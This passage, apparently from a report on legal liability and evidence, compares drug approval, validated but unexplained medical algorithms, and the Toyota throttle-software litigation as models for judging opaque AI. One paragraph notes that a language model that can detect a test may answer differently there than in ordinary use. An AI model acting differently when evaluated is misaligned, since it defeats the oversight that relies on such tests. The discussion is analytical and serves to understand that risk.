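Some very rare genetic diseases have too few patients for a trial the size of CAST. A mutation may be known in only one child. In 2025, doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby, KJ Muldoon, whose severe enzyme deficiency let ammonia build up in the blood. They designed a gene-editing treatment for one of the baby's mutations. Afterwards, the baby could eat more protein and needed less medication.

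FDA officials proposed a route to approval for such treatments in a medical journal in November 2025, and the agency issued its first draft guidance on it on 23 February 2026 (Ropes & Gray, 2026). Under the FDA's *Considerations for the use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026), a developer identifies a specific biological abnormality clearly connected to the disease and designs a treatment to target it. The developer also needs good information about how untreated patients fare. After treatment, it must confirm that the drug reached or edited its target and show that patients did better.

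The framework keeps the substantial-evidence standard but changes how a developer can meet it. One small study may be enough, and it need not have a placebo group. Researchers can compare patients' condition after treatment with their condition before it and with the known course of the disease. If children with a disorder always lose the ability to walk by age four, and several treated children are still walking at seven, chance is an unlikely explanation. Laboratory data on the mechanism can then serve as the confirmatory evidence that the statute requires alongside a single trial.

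Mechanistic reasoning is better supported here than it was in CAST. The framework covers only diseases with a well-understood molecular or cellular cause, and the developer must still show that patients improve. CAST's doctors had confirmed that their drugs acted on the target but had only assumed that the drugs improved survival.

Safety is harder to establish. If ten patients take a treatment and none suffers serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as 26% (the upper 95% confidence limit). The FDA accepts that safety data will be limited at approval and expects to require further studies afterwards. It also wants laboratory tests for "off-target" edits (changes to the wrong part of the genome). A family whose child will otherwise die may accept the uncertainty, but it would be much harder to justify for a product offered to millions of healthy people.

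A second draft, the FDA's *Individualized Human Genome Editing Products* (2026), appeared on 27 October. *One BLA, Multiple Variants*, an article from the Michigan trade association MichBio, explains how the draft would extend the idea. A company could define in advance which parts of an editing treatment may vary, such as the guide molecule that directs the editor to a particular mutation. After approval, it could add versions for other mutations in the same gene using existing clinical evidence and new laboratory tests, without a new trial for each one. The company would still have to check every combination of guide and editor for unintended edits. MichBio cautions that the draft does not automatically establish that laboratory findings predict what happens to patients.

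The FDA issued both documents as non-binding drafts marked "not for implementation", and the comment period on the second ran until 27 November 2026. They are part of a broader change. Jensen (2026) reports in *FDA ‘reset’ continues with new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs* that the agency announced plans in October to "reimagine" how it regulates treatments for rare diseases. The drafts are good evidence of how the agency thinks about mechanism, but they do not create a settled legal standard that an AI developer or a claimant could rely on.

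### What approval is worth in a negligence suit

A company can still be liable for a drug that has passed all these tests. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court considered the case of Diana Levine, a Vermont musician who went to a clinic with a migraine. A physician assistant injected Wyeth's anti-nausea drug Phenergan by "IV push", which sends the drug into a vein quickly. Some of it entered an artery, Levine developed gangrene, and surgeons amputated her right hand and then her forearm. The FDA-approved label warned of gangrene from injection into an artery but did not tell clinicians to use a slower drip instead of IV push. A jury found Wyeth negligent and awarded Levine $7.4 million.

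Wyeth argued that the FDA's approval of the label blocked the claim. The Court rejected this argument six to three. FDA rules allowed Wyeth to strengthen a warning without waiting for permission, and the company remained responsible for its label at all times. The Court also observed that manufacturers have better access than the FDA to information about their drugs, especially when new risks emerge after sale. Wyeth could have won on this point with "clear evidence" that the FDA would have refused the stronger warning. But in 2011 and 2013, the Court blocked several kinds of claim against makers of generic drugs, because federal law requires those companies to copy the brand-name label.

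*Wyeth v. Levine* was about a known danger and a weak warning, so it did not decide how much testing is enough. It does mean that a company remains responsible after approval for learning from what happens to patients. An AI developer that tested its system carefully and then ignored reports of injuries would be in a similar position to a drug company that left an old label unchanged.

Comment k to section 402A of the American Law Institute's second *Restatement of Torts* (1965) exempts "unavoidably unsafe" products, including some prescription drugs, from strict liability if the maker prepares them properly and gives adequate warnings. Its main example is the rabies vaccine, which could cause serious injury but protected people from a terrible death. The comment also covers new drugs for which there has been too little time to gather full experience, if the available experience justifies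 selling them. A company that is careless in testing or warning can still be liable for negligence.

The American Law Institute's 1998 Restatement on product liability protects drug makers more than its earlier Restatement did. Under section 6(c), a drug's design is defective only if its foreseeable risks are so great, compared with its benefits, that reasonable doctors who knew of both would not prescribe it to any class of patients. Many courts have declined to adopt this rule, partly because the maker of a drug that helps one small group would escape liability for injuries to everyone else. A comment to section 6 still requires reasonable testing before sale, so a company cannot avoid liability by remaining ignorant. Neither Restatement treats a drug as defective merely because nobody knows how it works.

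Some states give approval more weight by statute. New Jersey presumes that an FDA-approved warning is adequate, and Texas presumes that a company is not liable for failing to warn if it gave the approved warnings. Claimants can sometimes rebut these presumptions. Michigan went furthest with a law from the 1990s that treated an approved and properly labelled drug as not defective, with narrow exceptions for companies that had deceived or bribed the FDA. Its legislature voted to repeal that protection in 2023. In states without such a statute, approval is usually evidence of reasonable care that a jury can weigh against the other evidence.

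### Differences between drugs and AI models

Drug approval is the strongest precedent for an AI developer who wants to rely on behavioural testing, because Congress chose that approach for products that can kill people. But several features of drug trials make the approach more reliable for drugs than it would be for a language model.

A drug such as lithium has the same chemical properties in a trial as in ordinary use. The people in the trial may behave differently because they know they are being watched, which is one reason trials use placebos and conceal who takes which treatment. A language model, by contrast, processes the text of the test itself. If the model can detect a difference between that text and ordinary use, its answers in the test may be a poor guide to its answers elsewhere, and a placebo group would not correct for this.

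Trial patients also resemble later patients in most relevant ways, because human bodies have much in common. But trials often exclude pregnant women and people with several illnesses, and doctors later prescribe the drug to both. A chatbot's users, by contrast, can type almost anything, and some will deliberately search for inputs that make it fail. Developers also retrain their models often, whereas an approved drug remains the same substance. Under the FDA's October draft, changing a single guide molecule in a gene-editing treatment would require new tests for unintended edits. A comparable rule for AI would require developers to repeat at least some safety tests whenever they changed a model's weights.

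The regulator's role is probably the most important difference in court. FDA reviewers examine a drug company's data before sale, and they can demand more studies or refuse approval. The United States has no such approval process for general-purpose AI models, so a developer usually decides for itself which tests to run and whether the results are good enough. A jury may give weight to FDA approval because an independent agency has checked the evidence, and the state presumptions depend on that check. A developer's own judgment that its model passed does not deserve the same weight, even if the developer ran as many tests as a drug company would.

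## Medical algorithms that are validated but not explained

Hospitals use software to analyse scans, photographs and patient records, and much of it relies on neural networks that nobody can fully explain. As with lithium, the case for using these tools depends on their results. To validate a tool, researchers compare its outputs with the correct answers for patients whose data the developer did not use in training. Scholars of health law and ethics disagree about whether good validation is enough.

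The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that it usually is. A structural engineer can explain why a bridge will stand because engineers know almost all the relevant physics, but medical knowledge is much patchier. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. Confident theories have also misled them, as in CAST. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much breast tissue as possible because they believed this would prevent cancer from recurring, until clinical trials disproved it. London therefore thinks a general preference for simpler but less accurate software would lead to more deaths.

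London's position requires a lot of testing. It would limit each tool to tasks on which researchers have checked its accuracy, using data from several settings. Before doctors rely on the tool, a prospective trial (one that follows new patients instead of using old records) should compare it with ordinary care on outcomes that matter to patients. Audits should continue afterwards.

The law professor Nicholson Price takes a similar position. According to Tech Xplore's *Law professor suggests a way to validate and integrate deep learning medical* (2018), he proposes that developers should follow sound procedures and train on high-quality data, that someone should verify the results on independent data, and that the tool should meet performance standards in real use. In *Regulating Black-Box Medicine* (2017), Price also argues that developers should have to disclose the information underlying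 their algorithms, so that hospitals and insurers, as well as the FDA, can evaluate them.

### Explanations added afterwards

One compromise is to keep the neural network and attach an explanation to each answer. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2021) argues against requiring this. The usual method is to train a second, simpler model to imitate the network's outputs and present that model as the explanation. The network still makes the decision, and the explanation may have nothing to do with how it did so. The paper calls the result "ersatz understanding". Changing a few pixels in an image can also produce a very different explanation, and a plausible explanation may make a doctor overconfident.

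Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) shows how an explanation can fit a model's outputs and still be false. It describes a model that uses age and criminal history, but not race, to predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Because race is correlated with both in the data, a second model built to imitate the first could match most of its predictions using race alone. The second model would then give defendants a reason that the original never used.

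For medical images, the explanation is often a heat map that highlights the areas that most influenced the network's answer. It does not show how the network used those areas. Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform* reports a test of seven heat-map methods on X-rays, covering ten common conditions. The maps identified signs of disease less well than human experts did. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) conclude that current explanation methods are unlikely to support decisions about individual patients, and recommend thorough validation instead.

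Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) defend these methods in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, an article in the *Hastings Center Report*, argues that even approximate explanations can help doctors predict how a tool will behave and justify their decisions, and can improve the combined accuracy of doctors and software. That may well be true, but it would not help a developer that had to show it understood its product. Rudin suggests calling many of these explanations "summaries of predictions", which would make them another form of behavioural evidence.

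### Models that people can read

Rudin calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to understand or if a company keeps it secret. Rudin's alternative is a tool whose whole calculation people can follow, such as a short list of rules. COMPAS, a secret program that American courts use to predict reoffending, takes more than 130 inputs, but according to Rudin it is no more accurate than three simple rules based on age and past crimes. With that many inputs, if clerks mistype 1% of the entries, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error.

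Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate, and reports never having come across a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box. The evidence is strongest for data that fit in a table, such as age and blood pressure. For images, Rudin accepts that neural networks have brought major gains, but thinks developers can build some readability into them without losing accuracy.

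Babic and colleagues share Rudin's distrust of explanations added afterwards, but they take it as a reason to test black boxes more thoroughly. They expect readable models to lose accuracy on images and genetic data. They make an exception for decisions such as who gets a scarce dialysis machine, because fairness may require a rule that people can inspect in advance.

The disagreement is therefore partly about how much accuracy a readable model would lose on a particular task, which can be measured. If it would lose none, Learned Hand's formula counts against a developer who chose an opaque model, because readability would have been a low-burden precaution. A chatbot developer has a stronger defence, since nobody has built a readable program that can do what a large language model does.

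### The pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low risk

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes an American research project from the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one set of records, they had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler method that adds up a weight for each of the patient's characteristics. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing would give 0.5.

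The project also tested a less accurate system that produced readable rules. One rule assigned pneumonia patients with asthma a lower risk of dying than other patients. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the pattern in the records was real. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. If a hospital had used the rule to decide whom to send home, it would have denied asthma patients the care that was keeping them alive.

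An ordinary accuracy test could not have exposed the problem. Researchers normally train a model on some of the records and test it on the rest, and the asthma patients in both groups had received the same intensive care. Suppose 5% of them died with this care and 20% would have died at home. A model that predicted 5% would look more accurate on the test records than one that predicted 20%.

The researchers inferred that the neural networks must have learned the asthma rule from the same kind of data, but nobody found the rule inside them. They knew ways to correct it, such as removing asthma from the inputs, but decided not to use the networks on patients because they could not tell what other errors of this kind remained. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received extra care that made them look low-risk. They chose logistic regression instead, which made the same mistake about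 asthma but let them correct it by changing a single weight.

About twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues applied a newer kind of readable model to records of 14,199 patients. The model gives each of 46 characteristics its own risk graph and adds the results, along with those for a few pairs of characteristics. Its AUC was 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression, so readability did not require a loss of accuracy here. The asthma error appeared again, but this time the researchers could see it on a graph and delete it. The graphs also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably for similar reasons.

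London draws a different lesson from the same case. The records showed who died under existing care but not who would have died without it, so the mistake was to use the model for a decision nobody had validated. That seems correct, but the most direct way to validate the decision would have been to send some asthma patients home and count the deaths, whereas reading the rule exposed the danger without harming anyone.

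A researcher could also have run a safer behavioural test by giving the neural network the same patient twice, once with asthma and once without, and checking whether asthma lowered the risk score. With 46 characteristics, testing each one this way would have been practical. Someone with medical knowledge would still have had to recognise the result as dangerous. This kind of test is much harder for a photograph or a chatbot conversation, which has no short list of characteristics to change.

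### Two trials with real patients

The trial of IDx-DR shows what good behavioural evidence can look like. The system examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes and gives a result without a doctor checking the image. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested it on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. The company locked the software before the trial, and the investigators set the scores it had to reach in advance. Existing clinic staff took the photographs after four hours of training. Specialist photographers and an independent reading centre supplied the correct answers.

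Of the 819 people with usable results, 198 had more than mild disease, and the system identified 173 of them. It cleared 556 of the other 621. After statistical adjustment, its sensitivity (the share of those cases it detected) was 87.2%, against a target of 85%, and its specificity (the share of the others it cleared) was 90.7%, against a target of 82.5%. In 2018, it became the first diagnostic AI system that the FDA authorised to work without a doctor's interpretation.

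An almost identical version of IDx-DR had earlier achieved a sensitivity of 97% on laboratory images. Among 200 clinic patients with the disease, the system would miss six at that sensitivity and about 26 at the sensitivity measured in the trial. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the gap partly to less expert photography and partly to a stricter standard for the correct answer, so the laboratory figure probably overstated the system's accuracy. IDx-DR is only partly a black box, because it has separate detectors for the kinds of damage that eye doctors look for, such as small haemorrhages, although most of these detectors are neural networks.

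IDx-DR's performance has varied in other settings. Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, tested it on 875 patients at a German diabetes hospital. They did not use drops to widen the pupils or let staff retake photographs that the software had rejected. Only 63.4% of patients received a result, compared with 96.1% in the American trial, which allowed both. Among those patients, the system rated the disease as milder than an eye specialist did in 4.8% of cases and as more severe in 41%. In a Dutch study described in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, the system's sensitivity was 91% under one grading standard and 68% under another.

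A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening compared patients' later outcomes (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each X-ray. In the other group, AI software decided whether one or two radiologists should read each X-ray and helped them find suspicious areas.

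Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The software could have been finding extra cancers that would never have caused harm, so the trial's main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next appointment. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The difference could have been due to chance, but the investigators had set out to show that AI screening was no more than 20% worse, and the upper confidence limit was 18%.

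As in a drug trial, this comparison is informative even without an explanation of how the software works. But the trial tested the software together with Swedish radiologists, so it provides little evidence about a clinic that uses the software without them. It also did not measure deaths.

### The Epic sepsis model

Hundreds of American hospitals adopted another unexplained tool on much weaker evidence. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software, released a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs and can kill quickly. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

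Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays and published the results in 2021 as *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. The AUC was 0.63. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%), even though it flagged 18% of all patients. Only 12% of those alerts were correct. It identified just 183 sepsis patients whom doctors had not treated promptly.

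The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when clinicians intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Epic's arithmetic was correct, but the model was partly predicting what doctors had already noticed. It also used antibiotics as an input. This first version was a form of logistic regression, so it was opaque mainly because Epic kept it secret. An outside expert with access to the formula could have seen that it included antibiotics and asked what the model was predicting.

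*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUCs elsewhere ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Epic's second version, released in 2022, combines many decision trees, which makes it harder to interpret than the first, but hospitals can adjust it using their own past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covers 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The new version outperformed the old one at all four, which supports London's view that a simpler model is not necessarily safer. The table gives the results when each health system set its alerts to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

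| Health system | AUC | Score that triggers an alert | Share of flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

If Michigan had copied Emory's alert setting of 37, it would have missed many more patients. A hospital therefore needs results from its own patients, even for a tool that works well elsewhere. A prospective test is better than one on old records because it includes the staff, equipment and delays of ordinary use. The test also has to match the decision the tool will influence, as the asthma case shows. Hospitals need to repeat the test because patients and software change, and because alerts can alter how doctors treat patients and record sepsis. Validation that meets these conditions can be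 enough without an explanation.

A small hospital may struggle to validate a sepsis tool on its own patients. If it sees only 50 sepsis cases during a test and the tool catches 30, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 74%. The hospital may have to test for longer or pool results with similar hospitals. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot has a bigger problem, because its users choose the tasks. It could still validate the model for particular uses, such as answering questions about medication in one language, but a good result there would be weak evidence about how the model behaves with a suicidal teenager.

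### What the FDA asks of AI devices

The FDA regulates much diagnostic software as a medical device, and it has authorised many tools that nobody can fully explain. The evidence it requires depends on the route to market. The highest-risk devices need premarket approval, a detailed review of safety and effectiveness. IDx-DR used the De Novo route, which is for lower-risk devices with no existing equivalent. But most AI devices have reached the market through a 510(k) application, in which the company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Babic and colleagues point out that this usually requires no clinical trial, and they would like the agency to demand more trials for higher-risk tools. FDA clearance of an AI device can therefore require much less evidence than approval of a drug.

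Developers can improve software after sale, but a change may make it worse. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) lets a company seek permission for future changes in its original application. According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, the plan has three parts: the intended changes; the methods for developing, validating and introducing them; and an assessment of their effects.

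The maker of an eye-screening system might submit a plan to the FDA for retraining it to work with a new camera, specifying which images it will use and how accurate the new version must be before release. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make that change without a new application. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that some modifications will still require a new application. Adding a different eye disease would be a likely example. The FDA's guidance is not legally binding, as the law firm Knobbe Martens points out.

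A change plan deals with validation going out of date when the software changes, but it does not ensure that each hospital checks the tool on its own patients. Wong and colleagues report that health systems commonly introduce sepsis tools without this check.

### Who is responsible for relying on an unexplained tool

A developer's position in court may depend on which FDA route it used. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that premarket approval of a device blocks most state-law claims that its design or warnings should have been different. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), it had allowed claims over a device cleared through the 510(k) route, because that review examined equivalence to an existing device rather than safety. Most AI devices are cleared through 510(k), so their makers remain open to negligence claims. Someone harmed by a tool like the first Epic model could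 argue that a careful developer would have tested it against a better definition of sepsis.

*Medical Malpractice and Black-Box Medicine* (Price, 2017) proposes a limited duty to investigate for hospitals and doctors. They are poorly placed to judge an algorithm's accuracy, but they can check the developer's expertise and whether anyone independent has validated the tool. Similarly, the shipowner in *Sieracki* did not have to dismantle the ship. Under Price's test, a hospital that installed Epic's model in 2018 should have noticed that no one independent had validated it. After 2021, the hospital would also have had to consider a published study with poor results. More than 100 organisations were still using the original model in August 2025, according to Wong and colleagues. Some of them may have recorded good results of their own, and those records would be their best defence.

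A claimant would still have to prove causation. If the software failed to alert staff, the patient would have to show either that a better tool would have led to earlier treatment, or that staff had relied on the lack of an alert and stopped watching for sepsis themselves.

Doctors may eventually face the opposite risk. Malpractice law compares a doctor's conduct with that of competent colleagues, and Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau argue that this standard will require doctors to use machine diagnosis once it is shown to be superior. On that view, a doctor could be negligent for rejecting a well-validated tool merely because nobody can explain it. They also worry that this duty could eventually make diagnosis worse if doctors rely on the machines too heavily.

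Contracts can move some of this risk. IDx-DR's manufacturer accepts liability that would otherwise fall on clinicians, an arrangement that *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls innovative but exceptional.

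## Toyota's throttle software: vehicle tests against source-code inspection

Car software, like the first Epic sepsis model, is opaque to outsiders mainly because its maker keeps it secret. Programmers write it as source code, which people can read, so an engineer who obtains the code can inspect it as well as test the car. Two teams did both with Toyota's electronic throttle between 2010 and 2013. One found no software fault that would explain drivers' reports of cars speeding up by themselves, while the other found many faults that it thought could explain them. A jury held Toyota liable.

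### The complaints and the NASA study

The throttle valve controls how much air enters an engine, and so how much power it produces. From the 2002 model year, Toyota replaced the Camry's mechanical link between the accelerator pedal and this valve with sensors, a small motor and software. In 2009 and 2010, it recalled cars because floor mats could trap the pedal or the pedal itself could stick. Claims Journal (2013) reports that the recalls led to many lawsuits. Some claimants blamed the electronics, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, asked NASA to investigate.

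NHTSA received 426,911 complaints about all makes of vehicle from 2000 to 2010. Of these, 9,698 described unintended acceleration, including 3,054 in Toyotas, of which 831 were in Camrys. Such reports were rare, at about one a year for every 100,000 vehicles. They rose after publicity, but did not rise consistently when Toyota introduced the electronic throttle.

NASA's engineers asked what kind of fault could open the throttle wide, leave no error code and then disappear. They had access to Toyota's designs, engineers and source code. They ran automated checking tools on more than 280,000 lines of code, built computer models of the throttle functions and compared them with real hardware. They also exposed six cars bought from owners who had complained to electromagnetic interference well above the levels used in certification. Some engines slowed or stalled, but no throttle opened.

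In a pedal from one complainant's car, the engineers found a tin whisker, a hair-like metal crystal that had caused a short circuit between the two pedal sensors. With this fault, the car could respond jerkily and reach full throttle when the driver pressed the pedal slowly, but releasing the pedal closed the throttle. A second, very specific fault could in theory make the car accelerate by itself. But such faults should usually leave error codes, and Toyota's warranty records did not show the expected pattern. The other possibility was a software malfunction that opened the throttle without the backup chip detecting it. NASA searched the code for a way this could happen and found none.

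The U.S. Department of Transportation announced the result in 2011, quoting a NASA engineer who said NASA had found no evidence of an electronic cause. NASA was more careful in its full report. It judged the electronics an unlikely cause of the large throttle openings, but added that no reasonable amount of testing or analysis could prove such a complex system free of errors. The lack of proof that the system had caused an incident therefore "does not vindicate the system".

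### Barr's review of the code

Toyota agreed in April 2011 to let claimants' experts examine its code, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toyota agrees to reveal computer code in sudden-acceleration cases*. One of the claimants' lawyers expected the review to take up to a year and cost as much as $1.5 million. A similar review before sale might have cost Toyota about $1.50 per car, spread over a million cars.

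The claimants hired Michael Barr, a specialist in embedded software (programs built into devices). *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (Barr, 2013) describes how he led seven engineers who worked from January 2012 in a secure room in Maryland. They spent longer on the code than NASA had and examined parts NASA had not, including the program on the backup chip. Barr's first expert report on this second review ran to more than 800 pages.

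The main processor in a 2005 Camry runs 24 small programs, or tasks, all of which should keep running while the car is on. Barr's slides for an Oklahoma trial, *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, concentrate on one that the lawyers called Task X to protect Toyota's secrets. Task X works out how far the throttle should open, and a separate task drives the motor that opens it. If Task X stops, which Barr called "task death", the motor task can hold the throttle at the last position it received, whatever the driver does with the accelerator.

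Changing a single 0 or 1 in the processor's record of which tasks should run can stop a task. An electrical disturbance might cause such an error, as might a bug that makes one part of the program overwrite another part's memory. NASA had believed that the main processor's memory could detect and correct these errors, but Barr found that the 2005 Camry lacked this protection. Toyota had told NASA that the program used at most 41% of its stack, a 4,096-byte area for work in progress. Barr calculated 94%, without counting functions that call themselves, whose stack use is hard to predict. If the stack overflows, it can overwrite the data next to it.

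Toyota had built in several protections against such faults. Barr thought that each had a gap.

| Protection | Purpose | Gap that Barr reported |
|---|---|---|
| Second copies of important values | Reveal corrupted memory | No second copy of the throttle command or of the record of running tasks |
| Five fail-safe modes | Limit or cut engine power after a fault | All five were part of Task X, so they stopped when it did |
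| Watchdog | Restart the processor if the software stops working | Could not detect the death of most tasks |
| Backup chip | Check the main processor | Responded to the death of Task X only after a change at the brake pedal |

The claimants' experts also tested cars. In one test, they deliberately stopped Task X in a Camry with cruise control set to 68 miles per hour. The car passed 90 miles per hour, and no fail-safe acted for 30 seconds. If the driver was already touching the brake when the task stopped, the backup chip would not intervene until the driver took that foot completely off the brake, which few people would do in a runaway car.

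Barr also criticised how Toyota had produced the software. The company had no system for tracking bugs, and its supplier Denso had never given Toyota the source code for the backup chip, so Toyota could not have reviewed it. MISRA-C, the car industry's voluntary set of programming rules, bans constructions that often lead to errors. According to Safety Research & Strategies (2013), a consultancy strongly critical of Toyota, NASA checked the software against 35 of these rules and counted 7,134 violations, while Barr checked it against the 2004 edition and counted 81,514.

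The software appendix to NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* lists many breaches of Toyota's own coding rules but cautions that a breach does not necessarily mean there is a risk. Philip Koopman, a computer engineer who also testified for the claimants, cited a rule of thumb that for every 30 violations, there are about three minor bugs and one major one. Applied to Barr's count, the rule would predict about 2,700 major bugs. It is therefore more useful as a warning about careless programming than as an estimate of how many dangerous faults the car had.

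### *Bookout v. Toyota*

In September 2007, Jean Bookout was leaving an Oklahoma highway in a 2005 Camry when, by her account, the car sped up and the brakes did not stop it. Safety Research & Strategies reports that she pulled the parking brake, which left skid marks 150 and 25 feet long. The car crossed the road at the bottom of the ramp and hit an embankment. Bookout was badly hurt, and her passenger, Barbara Schwarz, died.

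At the trial in October 2013, Barr testified that the death of Task X was more likely than not the cause. Barr could not say with certainty which defect had stopped the task, because restarting the car erases the evidence and Toyota had not designed the software to keep a record. Schmitz's *Jury Finds 'Reckless Disregard' in Toyota Unintended-Acceleration Death* reports that the jury ordered Toyota to pay $3 million in compensation. The jury also found that the company had shown "reckless disregard", which allowed it to consider punitive damages. Toyota settled for an undisclosed sum within hours, before the jury could set those damages.

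Toyota had won three earlier trials, but Barr points out that this was the first jury to hear evidence of software defects. The claimants' lawyer thought the verdict was also based partly on the skid marks, which suggested that Bookout had been trying to stop. Because the case settled, no appeal court reviewed the findings, so *Bookout* shows what can persuade a jury but does not set a binding rule on how much a manufacturer must inspect.

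### Reasons to doubt the software explanation

A driver who mistakes the accelerator for the brake will report that the car surged and the brakes failed, and mechanics will find nothing wrong with the car. A brief software fault would lead to the same report and the same finding. NASA accepted that pedal error causes some of these incidents but found no reliable way to estimate how many.

NASA's engineers never found a Toyota that would naturally and repeatedly produce a large throttle opening. The tests that Barr relied on began with someone deliberately stopping a task. They are good evidence of what a Camry would do after Task X stopped, but they do not show how often it stops on the road. A Toyota witness said, in testimony that Barr quotes, that all software has bugs, so the issue is whether a particular bug is important.

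Both NASA's team and Barr's team read code and tested vehicles, although the dispute is sometimes described as a contest between the two methods. The teams differed in how long they had and how much they saw. NASA's software study took about four months and did not include the backup chip's code, and its engineers were wrong about some aspects of the memory. Barr's team worked for people suing Toyota, but its findings about missing protections were specific enough for Toyota's experts to check. Those findings are strong evidence that Toyota could have built a safer system, but much weaker evidence that software caused most of the complaints.

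### The St. John ruling

Two weeks before the Oklahoma verdict, a federal court in California had to decide what claimants could do if they had not identified a bug. In 2009, Ida St. John, who was 83, stopped her 2005 Camry at a sign outside a school in Georgia. She testified that when she took her foot off the brake, the car shot forward through the school yard, and braking did not slow it. It hit a brick column by the gymnasium. Toyota's experts included two neurologists and an occupational therapist, who gave evidence about her medical condition and risk factors as a driver.

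In *In re Toyota Motor Corp. Unintended Acceleration Marketing, Sales Practices*, the federal judge James Selna (2013) limited the software evidence considerably. One expert had named a specific "full-throttle bug", but OC Weekly reports that this came four months after the deadline, and Selna struck it out. He also observed that the experts could have tested the supposed bug but had not. Selna allowed Barr to explain how a task might die, but not to tell the jury that this had caused the crash or to discuss the death of Task X in particular. By Barr's own account, the death of Task X freezes the throttle command at its current value, which does not fit a car that began from a standstill.

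Selna nevertheless held that the claim for defective design could go to a jury, because Georgia law does not require a claimant to identify the exact defect. He was struck by an example in the American Law Institute's Restatement. The steering of a nearly new car fails, and an expert can name four possible defects but cannot say which was responsible. A jury may still infer that some defect caused the crash. Selna also allowed more room for circumstantial evidence because the Camry did not record software failures, and a company cannot easily insist that an injured person produce records its product does not keep.

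Another expert for the claimants criticised Toyota's response to an earlier incident. Toyota's investigators had ruled out the throttle's mechanical parts, but they had not removed the engine computer or looked any further. Selna let the jury hear about similar incidents as evidence that Toyota had notice of a problem. The expert's criticism bears more directly on the duty to investigate than the argument about bugs does, because it concerns what a company does after ruling out the likely explanations.

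Selna dismissed the separate negligence claim, leaving only the claims for defective design and failure to warn. According to Midpage, a legal research site, he dismissed it because Georgia law did not allow a claim for negligent design. The ruling therefore helps claimants prove that a product was defective, but it did not settle whether Toyota had investigated with reasonable care. In December 2013, the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2013) set up an intensive settlement process for the remaining injury and death cases.

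### Why testing cannot show one failure in a billion hours

Two papers from 1993 explain why longer vehicle testing would not have settled the dispute over Toyota's software if it had to meet the most demanding safety targets. Airliner systems, for example, often have to meet a target of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculate in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of one such failure.

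Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a slightly stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. If failures occur at a constant rate λ per hour, the chance of at least one in t hours is

1 − e<sup>−λt</sup>.

Setting this to 10<sup>−9</sup> with t = 10 gives a rate of about 10<sup>−10</sup> per hour, or one failure every ten billion hours on average. A tester running one copy of the system would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years.

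The tester might instead hope to see no failures at all. By the rule of three, showing a rate below one in a billion hours with 95% confidence takes about three billion failure-free hours. Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result by a more lenient route. Suppose that a tester starts with no reason to favour one failure rate over another, and the system then runs for T hours without failing. The chance that it will run for a further t hours without failing is

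T/(T + t).

A system that has run for a billion hours without failure has only an even chance of running for another billion without one. Better odds require longer testing or some other reason to trust the system.

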